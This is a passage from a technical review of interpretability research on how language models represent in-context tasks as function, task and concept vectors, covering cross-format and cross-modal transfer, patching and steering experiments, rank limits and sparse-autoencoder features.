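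Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B were in the top ten for all three formats, yet even their outputs were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Separate heads for each format therefore do not explain the difference either. Instructions and demonstrations, by contrast, mostly engage different heads.

Opiełka and colleagues then tested whether a head's average output in one format helps in another. They patched it into a corrupted prompt, as in the ordinary AIE search. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

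| Average output from | Patched into | Highest AIE |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Patching in a single attention head's average activation from multiple-choice prompts can raise the probability of the correct open-ended answer by 23 percentage points, even though the vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal. Patching from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts has very little effect. One reason may be that the model still has to compare the options and find the right letter, which an average over other prompts cannot supply.

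Near-orthogonal vectors can still share a component. Suppose that each function vector is the sum of a format part **f** of length 3 and a relation part **r** of length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular to each other. The cosine similarities are then:

same format, different relations: (**f** + **r₁**) · (**f** + **r₂**) / 10 = 9/10 = 0.9

same relation, different formats: (**f₁** + **r**) · (**f₂** + **r**) / 10 = 1/10 = 0.1

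These invented lengths reproduce the observed pattern even though both formats contain the same representation of the relation. The cosine similarities therefore do not establish Opiełka and colleagues' claim that any abstract representation in the function vectors is not linearly accessible across formats. A stronger test would first subtract each format's average over all relations, which removes **f**, and then compare what remains.

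### Selecting heads by similarity

To find heads that represent a relation in the same way across formats, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they took its output vᵢ at the last token of every prompt i and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. They compared these similarities with a table D, in which Dᵢₖ is 1 if prompts i and k show the same relation and 0 if they do not. The head's score is the Spearman rank correlation between the two:

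score = ρ( cos(vᵢ, vₖ), Dᵢₖ ), over all pairs i < k

A high score means that prompts for the same relation produce similar outputs, whatever their format. The 1,050 prompts form 550,725 pairs, but four prompts with invented similarities are enough to show how it works:

| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Head X | Head Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
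| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Head X responds mainly to the relation and scores 0.83, while head Y responds mainly to the format and scores −0.83. Head Y could still have the higher AIE, because the similarity score doesn't depend on the model's answer.

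The concept vector for a prompt p is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest similarity scores, a set C:

cₚ = Σ aₗⱼ(p), over the heads in C

Concept vectors are computed with the same formula as function vectors, but the heads are chosen differently. The vectors grouped by relation across formats, though they kept some trace of the question type, and those sharing a question type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.55. Because the heads were selected for grouping by relation, clearer evidence comes from comparing them with the heads behind function vectors and from injecting the concept vectors.

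The two sets of heads lie in similar layers but are largely different. The table gives the number of heads that the two rankings share, and the number expected if both had picked 100 heads at random:

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
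| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The best heads for one purpose are therefore rarely the best for the other. Further down the rankings, though, the overlap is about three to seven times that expected by chance, so the two properties are not independent, and many heads seem to both represent the relation fairly consistently and have some effect on the answer. The similarity score also favours heads that represent all seven relations, so it may miss a head that specialises in one.

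### Steering an ambiguous prompt

Opiełka and colleagues compared the two vectors on prompts with conflicting demonstrations. Each prompt gave three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two English-French translations. The models tended to continue with the most recent task and translate the query. The researchers added a vector at the last token to push the models back towards the first relation.

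With the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to "sa", the beginning of the French "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
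| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector works best when it comes from English open-ended prompts. With a function vector from French prompts, the model produces the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which are suitable antonyms in the wrong language. With one from multiple-choice prompts, the model starts to write an option in brackets. The concept vector boosts "sweet" the most for all three prompt types.

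Across all relations, function vectors usually gave larger gains when the formats matched, but often lost those gains when the formats differed, especially with multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller but more stable effects. In all four models, injecting concept vectors from different formats produced more similar next-token distributions than injecting function vectors did. The unwanted shift towards French occurred only in the larger models. Function vectors from Spanish prompts caused almost the same shift towards French, so the function vector seems to contain a general signal for translation or a foreign language as well as the relation.

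The intervention may exaggerate these side effects because it enlarges the format part of the vector along with the relation part. The best setting multiplied a sum of five heads by 10 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 15 for Qwen 2.5 72B. In the patching experiment, by contrast, one head's unscaled average from multiple-choice prompts helped the model find the correct word.

Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, and none of their top five heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked among the top five in any cross-format patching test. The ambiguous prompts, by contrast, already contained antonym examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors, unlike function vectors, cannot start a task and can only strengthen one that the prompt already presents.

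A further experiment supports this reading. The researchers mixed Spanish antonym pairs with Spanish-English translations, then added a concept vector from English antonym prompts. For the query "vivo" ("alive"), adding the vector pushed the model towards the Spanish "muerto" ("dead") rather than an English word. The vector appears to supply the relation while the prompt determines the language. The effects were weaker than in the original version.

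How the concept heads normally contribute remains unknown. They might detect the relation and pass it to the function vector heads, which would then start the task. Or they might belong to a backup circuit, which the AIE search can easily miss. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could ablate both sets of heads, separately and together, or patch the concept heads and check whether the function vector changes.

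### Separate operations and languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They decomposed the model's activations into features, which are directions that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and traced how earlier features influence later ones. According to Willison's (2025) summary, the model uses similar circuits for this request in all three languages.

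The interventions are more informative than the similarity. The researchers could separately change the operation from antonym to synonym, the operand from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer. According to ht0324's review of the study, also titled *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, language-specific features are common near the input and output, and language-independent ones in the middle layers. ht0324 adds that Claude 3.5 Haiku has more language-independent features than smaller models, and that an intervention could require about four times a feature's activation. These experiments, like those with scaled vectors, may therefore push the model beyond its usual range.

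*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar arrangement in other models, which use shared circuits for equivalent queries. Intervening on a small set of features in the final layers changed the output language.

If every prompt used to build a function vector is in French, the vector can contain both a general antonym signal and a signal to write French, and injecting it adds both. A feature study can separate these signals, so finding separate parts for "antonym" and "French" does not conflict with a function vector that mixes the two. The concept vector that produced "muerto" from English prompts is also consistent with this explanation.

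The work on Claude changed the language but did not compare question types. In Llama 3.1 70B, where both were varied, the head outputs that make up function vectors transfer well between English and French open-ended prompts but hardly at all from either to multiple choice. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that function vectors carry task information from one language to another, for recognising emotions. These results are consistent with the near-orthogonality of open-ended and multiple-choice vectors, which was found by comparing the directions of whole vectors across a larger change to the prompt than a change of language.

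### From text to images

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a task learned from text carries over to images. They gave a model five text examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and saved the whole state at the separator before the answer, which is the task vector of Hendel and colleagues. They then gave the model an image, such as a picture that stands for a country, and replaced the state at the separator after the image, in the same layer, with the saved one.

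The six tasks covered capitals, currencies, scientific names of animals, names for their young, and the colours and flavours of foods. The table gives the average accuracy on image queries:

| Source of the task | LLaVA 1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image query alone | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| Vector from text examples | 32% | 31% | 51% |
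| Image examples in the prompt | – | 18% | 43% |
| Vector from image examples | – | 20% | 31% |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. With text examples in the prompt, the models often described the image or repeated part of the input instead of doing the task, and injecting the vector largely corrected this. Text vectors even did better than image vectors. Luo and colleagues suggest that image vectors are noisier because the model must also recognise what each picture shows. On naming capitals, however, Idefics2 was correct 71% of the time with image examples in its prompt and 61% with the text vector.

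Vision-language models often start from a language model, and vectors from that original model also worked in the vision-language model. For Idefics2, vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.89, and the language model's vectors gave 52% accuracy on image queries. Training on images must therefore have left much of the task representation intact. However, mismatched pairs of vectors had a similarity of 0.58, so the high similarity partly reflects what all such vectors have in common.

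Luo and colleagues also derived vectors from instructions. In Idefics2, one instruction gave about the same accuracy as five text examples, and averaging the two vectors improved on the five-example vector by 18%. This result helps interpret the gains Davidson and colleagues obtained by adding instruction and demonstration vectors. An average of two vectors is never longer than the longer of them, so greater length cannot explain the improvement here. The instruction may define the task in general terms while the examples show the form of the answer. Averaging may also reduce the effect of accidental features of the examples.

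This transfer is compatible with the format results for two reasons. First, overwriting a state tests whether it contains enough information to select the task, not whether text and image prompts produce the same vector. Second, the text and image examples shared a question-and-answer layout and asked for the same kinds of answer, so in those respects they differ less from each other than an open-ended prompt differs from a multiple-choice question.

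In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) studied relations that exist only in the picture, such as which object is above a cup. They ranked attention heads by average indirect effect (AIE) in OpenFlamingo 4B and Qwen3-VL 4B, using prompts with four example images. In the corrupted prompts, the answers named objects in other positions. For each relation, they summed the average outputs of the top ten heads into a vector and injected it into a prompt with one new image. They did not test transfer between text and images.

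The results are weaker than those for word tasks. On images of objects absent from the extraction data, Qwen3-VL scored 23.3% with the vector and 21.3% with four examples. Each synthetic image contains five objects besides the one in the question, so naming one of them at random would score 20%. Tuning the vector by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, with the model unchanged, raised accuracy to 72.2%. The model can evidently compute the relation given a suitable vector, but the heads do not produce one from four examples.

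Vectors did transfer between kinds of image. In OpenFlamingo, those from synthetic pictures worked about as well on photographs as vectors extracted from photographs. Fu and colleagues also combined the four vectors for above, below, left and right to handle diagonal positions. They used one example pair, x and y, to set the weights:

wₜ = P(y | x, vₜ) / Σₛ P(y | x, vₛ)

Here P(y | x, vₜ) is the probability of the correct object when the model receives the vector for relation t. If a lamp is above and to the right of a cup, the vectors for "above" and "right" should both make "lamp" fairly likely, so they receive most of the weight. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on diagonal relations was 45.1% with the weighted sum and 28.7% with four examples in the prompt. For OpenFlamingo, the figures were 16.8% and 8.1%.

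## When the vector is present and which tasks it fails to carry

The experiments with different formats took the vector only from the token just before the answer and mostly used tasks on which injection works. Other studies look for the vector elsewhere in the prompt or test tasks that a single vector may be unable to carry.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a study from Google DeepMind, examines both when the vector is present and which tasks it fails to carry. It tests the pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. It mainly uses the task vector of Hendel and colleagues, saved at the colon after the last "A" in prompts that alternate "Q:" and "A:". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly.

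### More demonstrations and two counting tasks

The researchers extracted vectors from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations and tested them on 14 simple tasks. On 12 of these, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations gave higher zero-shot accuracy. The models' accuracy with the demonstrations in the prompt also rose as demonstrations were added, and the ratio between the two accuracies stayed fairly stable. The state at one token therefore captures much of what additional demonstrations contribute.

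The two exceptions are counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. For example, the correct colour count for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". Even with 32 demonstrations, the vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in all three models, although few-shot accuracy improved substantially with more demonstrations.

Two other tasks in the set help narrow down why the vector fails to carry counting. The vector was able to carry the task of giving a word's length, which also has a number as its answer, and the task of giving the position of the only fruit in a list ("first" for "pear, coyote, capybara"), which also requires telling fruits from animals. Unlike these tasks, counting requires the model to keep a tally across the list, and the researchers suggest that the vector may be unable to convey this kind of tracking.

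The researchers repeated the experiments with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The counting tasks failed again. English-to-French translation and choosing the first of five words also failed, although both had transferred in Gemma 3. Some failures therefore depend on the model as well as the task.

As the number of demonstrations grew, vectors for the same task generally became shorter and more alike in the Gemma 3 models, but became longer and more varied in some Qwen3 models. Models therefore do not always converge towards a stable vector as they accumulate evidence.

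### Task identity and transferable vectors

The researchers also trained linear decoders to identify the task from the state at a single token. A linear decoder scores each task with a weighted sum of the state's coordinates and picks the task with the highest score. For each layer and token position, they used 100 states per task and held out a quarter for testing. With 14 tasks, random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

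After at least one complete demonstration, the decoders identified the task almost perfectly at every layout token: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the final colon. Vocabulary could explain part of this accuracy, since a prompt full of countries is easy to tell from one full of fruits. However, accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as choosing the last of five words and reversing a list of five.

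Transfer was much more restricted. The researchers saved the state at each layout token and patched it into the same token of a zero-shot prompt, using the best layer for each token. On most tasks, patching worked only at the final colon, and accuracy was close to zero at the other tokens. They call the transferable representation "just-in-time" because it appears just before the answer and has to form again for the next one.

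A decoder can use any difference between tasks, including one that the model ignores, so a state that identifies the task may not be able to make the model do it. A failed patch at an early token is also ambiguous, because the state there might contain usable information that later tokens do not read. To check this, the researchers patched states from other tokens into the final colon. States from the colon after "Q", which comes before the query, partly restored some tasks. In Qwen3 models, a vector from the final colon also had some effect when inserted at other tokens.

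The two kinds of information also overlap. In Gemma 3 27B, decoders trained on the other layout tokens and tested at the final colon identified every task correctly outside a group of list operations. Within that group they were right in 74.5% of cases, compared with about 6% for guessing. Much of the information that identifies the task therefore has the same form throughout the prompt, but it usually becomes usable for transfer only at the end.

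Function vectors showed the same restriction in Qwen3, working mainly at the final colon. This suggests the result does not depend on saving the whole residual stream.

### Longer answers and chained tasks

A transferable vector may cover only part of an answer. The researchers tested ten tasks with longer answers, such as giving the antonyms of three words or reversing a list, and six tasks that combine different operations. In one of these six, "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes" through an antonym, a capital city and a French translation.

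On some of the longer tasks, patching the final colon supported the whole answer, but on others accuracy fell from one word to the next. On the chained tasks, the vector usually produced only the first part of the answer. For example, the model would give "lower" but not continue with "Athens".

To find the later parts, the researchers intervened at the comma before each one. They used either the vector from the final colon or the state at the matching comma in a few-shot prompt. The table shows accuracy on the output right after the comma:

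| Model | Colon vector inserted at the comma | Comma vector inserted at the comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

The model therefore doesn't form a usable representation of the next operation until the comma. This representation covers only one step, since accuracy on anything after that output was at most 1.6%. The comma vectors still did worse than vectors for the same kinds of task performed on their own. The researchers suggest that the full representation of a later step may involve both the colon and the comma.

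Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested a much larger collection of tasks and reached a similar conclusion, that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each specific to a subtask. They built 3,096 few-shot tasks, with 30 input-output pairs each, from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. Earlier studies of task vectors usually covered a few dozen hand-picked tasks at most. In Llama 3 8B, injection worked best around layer 15 of 32, and its success varied greatly with the type of task. The variety of tasks makes it less likely that the DeepMind result applies only to artificial chains of word puzzles.

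### One vector as one demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts as a single demonstration, formed as a linear combination of the demonstrations in the prompt. They propose this as a reason why one vector may not be enough, even at the right token.

The conjecture comes from simplified transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax. These models learn linear regression, in which a hidden matrix W relates each input to its output by yᵢ = W xᵢ. Each demonstration consists of three tokens: the input, an arrow and the output. Dong and colleagues show that the training loss has critical points, where its slope vanishes, at which the first layer gives an arrow token the state

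x\* = Σᵢ βᵢ xᵢ and y\* = Σᵢ βᵢ yᵢ

up to scaling. The weights βᵢ are the same for inputs and outputs. Because the rule is linear, y\* = W x\*, so the combined pair is itself a correct demonstration of the rule.

The proof restricts the form of the model's weights, and training does not necessarily end at a given critical point. But in small models that Dong and colleagues trained, the learned weights closely matched the predicted pattern. The vectors did not improve the regression, since models did equally well without arrow tokens. According to the theory, the vectors become useful when training randomly drops tokens, because the arrows then hold spare copies of information about the demonstrations. When tokens can attend only to earlier ones, the theory also predicts more weight on later demonstrations. Dong and colleagues saw this trend in a real language model, and it agrees with the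 weights fitted without contextualization in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*.

When a zero-shot prompt receives this vector, the linear model has one demonstration to work from. Its prediction for a query x is proportional to

ŷ = y\* (x\* · x)

This amounts to multiplying x by the matrix y\* x\*ᵀ. Since x\* · x is a single number, every output is a multiple of y\*. The matrix therefore has rank one, where rank is the number of independent directions among a matrix's possible outputs.

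Suppose, for example, that (1, 0) represents "a" and (0, 1) represents "A", and the task is to switch the case of a letter. One demonstration, from "a" to "A", gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). This matrix correctly turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), but it turns (0, 1) into (0, 0), which represents neither letter. A demonstration from "A" to "a" gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Adding the two matrices gives one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which has rank two and switches both letters correctly.

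Dong and colleagues prove that this limitation is general. If a matrix of rank one turns x into y and y into x, both vectors must lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice returns x, so c² = 1. Therefore y must be either x, which is copying, or −x.

### Tasks that work in both directions

To test the prediction in Llama 7B, Dong and colleagues mixed demonstrations of a task with demonstrations of its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Every query still has one correct answer. Each cell gives accuracy with ten demonstrations, then with the task vector:

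| Task | Forward | Reverse | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| English to French | 83% / 84% | 82% / 70% | 54% / 35% |
| English to Italian | 84% / 78% | 82% / 74% | 70% / 47% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
| Present to past tense | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
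| Antonyms | 89% / 83% | – | 83% / 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% / 98% |

On the case-switching task, the vector produced the right letter but did not determine its case. Some of the other mixed tasks are hard even with demonstrations, so their low scores are only partly due to the vector. Still, the vector recovered only 51% to 67% of the few-shot accuracy on the mixed tasks other than copying and antonyms, compared with at least 84% on all but one of the one-way tasks. Dong and colleagues interpret copying and antonyms as the cases y = x and y = −x that the theory allows.

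The failures are clear, but the rank argument does not fully explain them. A rank-one matrix would also fail on one-way tasks. Its outputs all lie along the same line, so it could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" if those letters have distinct representations. Yet with the vector, Llama 7B capitalizes 91% of letters correctly. Later layers must therefore supply most of the mapping, and the linear model leaves out their contribution. The account of antonyms has a similar problem. "Big" and "small" share most of their meaning, so their representations are unlikely to be exact opposites.

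Another possibility is that the vector selects a relation that later layers can already apply. "Opposite" is a single familiar relation that works in both directions, whereas case-switching requires the model to choose between two relations based on the query. A symmetrical relation such as "is married to" could distinguish the two accounts. If the rank argument is right, a vector should fail on this relation, because spouses' names are not negatives of each other. If the vector instead selects a relation, it should succeed, provided the model has learned the couples well.

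Dong and colleagues also tried injecting several vectors. In Llama 13B, they gave the model a few ordinary demonstrations and replaced the state at every arrow with a task vector, each from a separate prompt with ten demonstrations. These are the results on the mixed tasks:

| Demonstrations in the new prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
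| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add 1.3 to 2.1 points, about the standard deviation between repeated trials. They also add data, because each vector summarises ten new demonstrations. If rank were the main obstacle, a second vector should give a larger gain, since the two-letter example needs only two vectors.

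The vector also helps more than an ordinary demonstration. With no demonstrations in the prompt, it gave 85.2% on the grammar tasks and 73.5% on translation, against 56.2% and 57.8% for one real demonstration without a vector. One demonstration was about as good only on factual knowledge. This is consistent with the conjecture, because a combination of ten examples can be more informative than any one of them, but that also means the comparison provides little support for the claim that the vector functions as a single demonstration.

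### Finding a negation and its scope

Negation is a harder test of whether a vector can carry a task that depends on the structure of a sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, compared two tasks on sentences from product and other reviews. One was to find the negating word, which was always "not", "no" or "n't". The other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope runs from "call" to "often". They tested GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on 1,078 sentences with ten demonstrations, asking for the scope in four formats:

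| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3 4B | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, for comparison | 64.5% | 65.1% | – |
| Negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Scope, copied out | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Scope, in brackets within the sentence | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| A 0 or 1 for every word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.7% |

They then extracted function vectors and task vectors and tested them, without demonstrations, on the queries that each model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations. They left out the format with zeros and ones. For the negating word, the vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 4B at the best layers. For the scope, accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%, with minimal effects in GPT-J. Task vectors did better than function vectors on scope, perhaps because overwriting a state also removes earlier computations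 that point to a different answer.

The success with negating words is weaker evidence than it looks, because only three answers are possible. A vector could do well by making those words more likely, without representing how to find a negation, but this shortcut would not work for scope.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may have trouble recognising that they must extract several tokens, or may not learn the concept of scope from the examples. Answer length cannot be the whole explanation, because injection also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was just the last word. The second explanation fits the few-shot results, which often fall below the simple baseline. If a model has not properly learned the task from its demonstrations, there is no good summary of the task to inject.

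### Ordering relations

In most of the tasks so far, each input has one expected answer, but a relation such as "less than" allows several, since 3 is less than many numbers. Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025), in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, tested this relation, a version with binary numbers, and divisibility. The prompts described each relation's general properties and gave only its basic steps, such as 1 < 2 and 2 < 3. The models then had to judge whether other statements were true, including some with numbers beyond the demonstrated range.

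The experiments varied the number of demonstrations and the range of new numbers from 1 to 150 in five open models, and from 1 to 75 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Each prompt contained 50 statements to judge for "less than" and 30 for divisibility. Adding demonstrations often stopped improving accuracy. On "less than", accuracy in Llama 3 and Mathstral levelled off after about 115 demonstrations, while in Gemma 2 and Qwen2-Math it declined slightly. On divisibility, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved until about 40 demonstrations and then levelled off.

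Dutta and colleagues explain the plateau with a different rank limit. They use the comparison between attention and gradient descent, in which each demonstration adds an outer product to a matrix. An outer product has rank one, so k demonstrations give

rank(ΔW) ≤ min(k, d)

where ΔW is the total change and d is the width of the model's internal vectors. In a small model with d = 16, trained on linear functions, accuracy indeed levelled off at about 16 demonstrations. But 16 examples are also enough to determine a linear function with 16 coefficients, so the model had little left to learn. The limit is even less likely to explain the plateaus in large models. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has d = 4,096, far above the 150 demonstrations in the longest prompts.

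Dutta and colleagues also plotted task vectors from Llama 3 in two dimensions. Vectors from prompts with 30 or fewer demonstrations formed fairly separate clusters, but those from longer prompts increasingly overlapped, starting at about 40 demonstrations for "less than" and 60 for divisibility. They interpret the overlap as a sign that the representation is saturated. However, vectors for simple word tasks in Gemma 3 also became more alike with more demonstrations, yet transferred well. Overlap could mean that the model has settled on the task or that it has stopped learning, and only injecting the vectors could show whether they work.

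### A subspace instead of a direction

The rank limits concern what one vector can make a model compute. Tang and colleagues ask a different question: how many directions a model needs to distinguish a whole family of tasks. In their theoretical model, the tasks share a subspace U with a small number of dimensions, and each task is a point in it:

w = Uβ

Here w is the task's full set of parameters and β is its few coordinates in the subspace. Demonstrations only have to determine β, so the error in estimating the task depends mainly on the subspace's dimension and much less on the model's width.

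The 68 to 73 dimensions that Tang and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B are compatible with one vector per task, because the vectors for 34 relations can each be a single point and still need dozens of dimensions together. The number of dimensions therefore describes how a collection of relations is laid out, and gives little evidence about whether one vector can carry a difficult mapping.

The method used to find the subspace also makes its content uncertain. It used layer 30 of 32, where patching the state at the last token restored almost all of the lost accuracy, while the same patch in layers 0 to 14 had almost no effect. It then selected directions that varied together with the unembedding vectors of the correct answers. Both choices favour directions that represent the answer. If the intact run has already computed "Paris" by layer 30, patching those directions into a corrupted run with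 the same query could simply transfer "Paris". Function vectors, by contrast, must work for new queries, and they lose their effect well before the last layers.

Some of the additional tests suggest that the subspace represents the relation. When Tang and colleagues wrote the same relations in three formats, states within the subspace clustered by relation and hardly at all by format, while the remaining dimensions showed the opposite pattern. But answers to the same relation also resemble one another, as the names of capitals do, so the clustering could instead reflect the answers. Patching in an average over other queries at an earlier layer would be a better test.

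The result also varies with the task and the test. In Qwen2.5 7B, 45 of 3,584 dimensions restored 83.7% of the lost accuracy. When Llama 3 8B had to infer whether to translate into French or Spanish, 92 dimensions restored 40.5%, while the whole state restored 72.0%. Tang and colleagues also injected the change produced by demonstrations into zero-shot prompts. Accuracy with the subspace was about 66%, while accuracy with only the dimensions outside it rose from 39% with one demonstration to 58% with 12. The remaining dimensions therefore carry useful information, even though patching them restored nothing in the main experiment.

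### Why an injection fails

When a vector fails to induce a task, the model may never have formed a compact summary of the task, and may instead go back to the demonstrations as it computes the answer. The summary may also be spread across several tokens or layers, so that one state contains only part of it. Or the state may contain the whole summary, but inserting it into a new prompt does not trigger the later computation.

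Blocking attention can test whether the model forms a compact summary of the demonstrations. An experimenter would run the full prompt but, from a chosen layer onwards, prevent the query and the final token from attending to the demonstrations. If accuracy holds up, the information the model needs has already moved out of the demonstrations by that layer. If accuracy collapses unless the block starts in the last few layers, the model depends on returning to the demonstrations. A decoder cannot replace this test, since it can recognise a counting task from a state that doesn't help the model count.

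Researchers can test whether a summary is distributed by patching several places at once and comparing the result with patching each one alone. The comma experiment shows that chained tasks involve more than one token. The state vector and the learnable task vector described earlier are suitable for testing distribution across layers, because both intervene at many layers. The DeepMind researchers suggest that such methods might work better on the counting tasks, but did not try them.

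Researchers can test the remaining explanation by changing the injection. They can add a vector to the state instead of overwriting it. Function vectors are added this way but also worked poorly on the counting tasks in Qwen3, so the information lost by overwriting is probably not the main cause of failure there. Researchers can also train the vector by gradient descent, as Fu's group did for spatial relations in images. If the trained vector works where the extracted one failed, the problem is either the vector that the examples produced or how the researchers extracted it.

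When the vector is inserted could also matter for counting and for negation scope. In a few-shot prompt, the model processes the query after the demonstrations, so it can mark each fruit or track the scope of a "not" along the way. In a zero-shot prompt, it processes the same words without any demonstrations of the task, and a vector inserted at the final colon cannot change that earlier processing. Inserting the vector at the query tokens, or patching those tokens as well as the colon, would test whether inserting it at the colon is too late.

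## From the vector to the answer

To answer, the model has to combine the function vector with the query, probably mostly in its middle layers, since injecting the vector in late layers fails. The steps are easiest to follow in the small symbol-predicting transformer from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). Each sequence comes from one of several random processes in which the next symbol depends on the current one, and the model has to identify the process. Its first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, attention in the second layer pools the encoded pairs into a task vector, and the second layer's MLP combines that vector with the current symbol to give the next symbol's probabilities. The encoding of a pair has to be non-linear because an average of linear encodings would record only how often each symbol occurs, so it would be the same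 for "red, blue, red, blue" and "red, red, blue, blue".

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) assigns part of the second step to attention heads. Some heads move the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and others rotate it within that set towards the correct one. Removing the first group made the model fail to recognise the task, while removing the second mainly lowered accuracy. The study classifies task vectors as part of task recognition, but vectors built from the second group steered open-ended generation best. Most tasks used to test function vectors are open-ended, so recognition alone is unlikely to explain how those vectors work.

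### Features that detect or execute a task

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are features like those traced in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used these features to decompose task vectors in the 18-layer model Gemma 1 2B. They studied 23 tasks, mostly from Todd and colleagues' collection. They computed each task vector by averaging the residual stream at the arrows of few-shot prompts, then added it at the arrow of a zero-shot prompt.

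Passing a task vector straight through the autoencoder worked poorly. The autoencoder returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and their sum had a weaker effect than the original vector. One reason is that autoencoders learn from individual states, while a task vector is an average of many.

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the features' weights according to their effect on the model. They started from the autoencoder's own weights θₖ, added the sum Σ θₖdₖ to zero-shot prompts, and used gradient descent to minimise

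L(θ) = −log p(correct answer) + λ Σ |θₖ|

where dₖ is the direction of feature k. The first term rewards weights that make the model do the task, and the second pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Across Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 models, this removed 50% to 80% of the features while keeping the vector's effect on the loss.

Among the remaining features were some that Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. These activate just before a task is completed. In ordinary web text, for example, the antonym feature activates on "and" in phrases such as "both import and domestic". The researchers later found task-detection features, which activate on the word that completes the task. One responds to "Long Term Target" when it follows a short-term target. The table shows how each kind's total activation divides between the tokens of few-shot prompts:

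| Token | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
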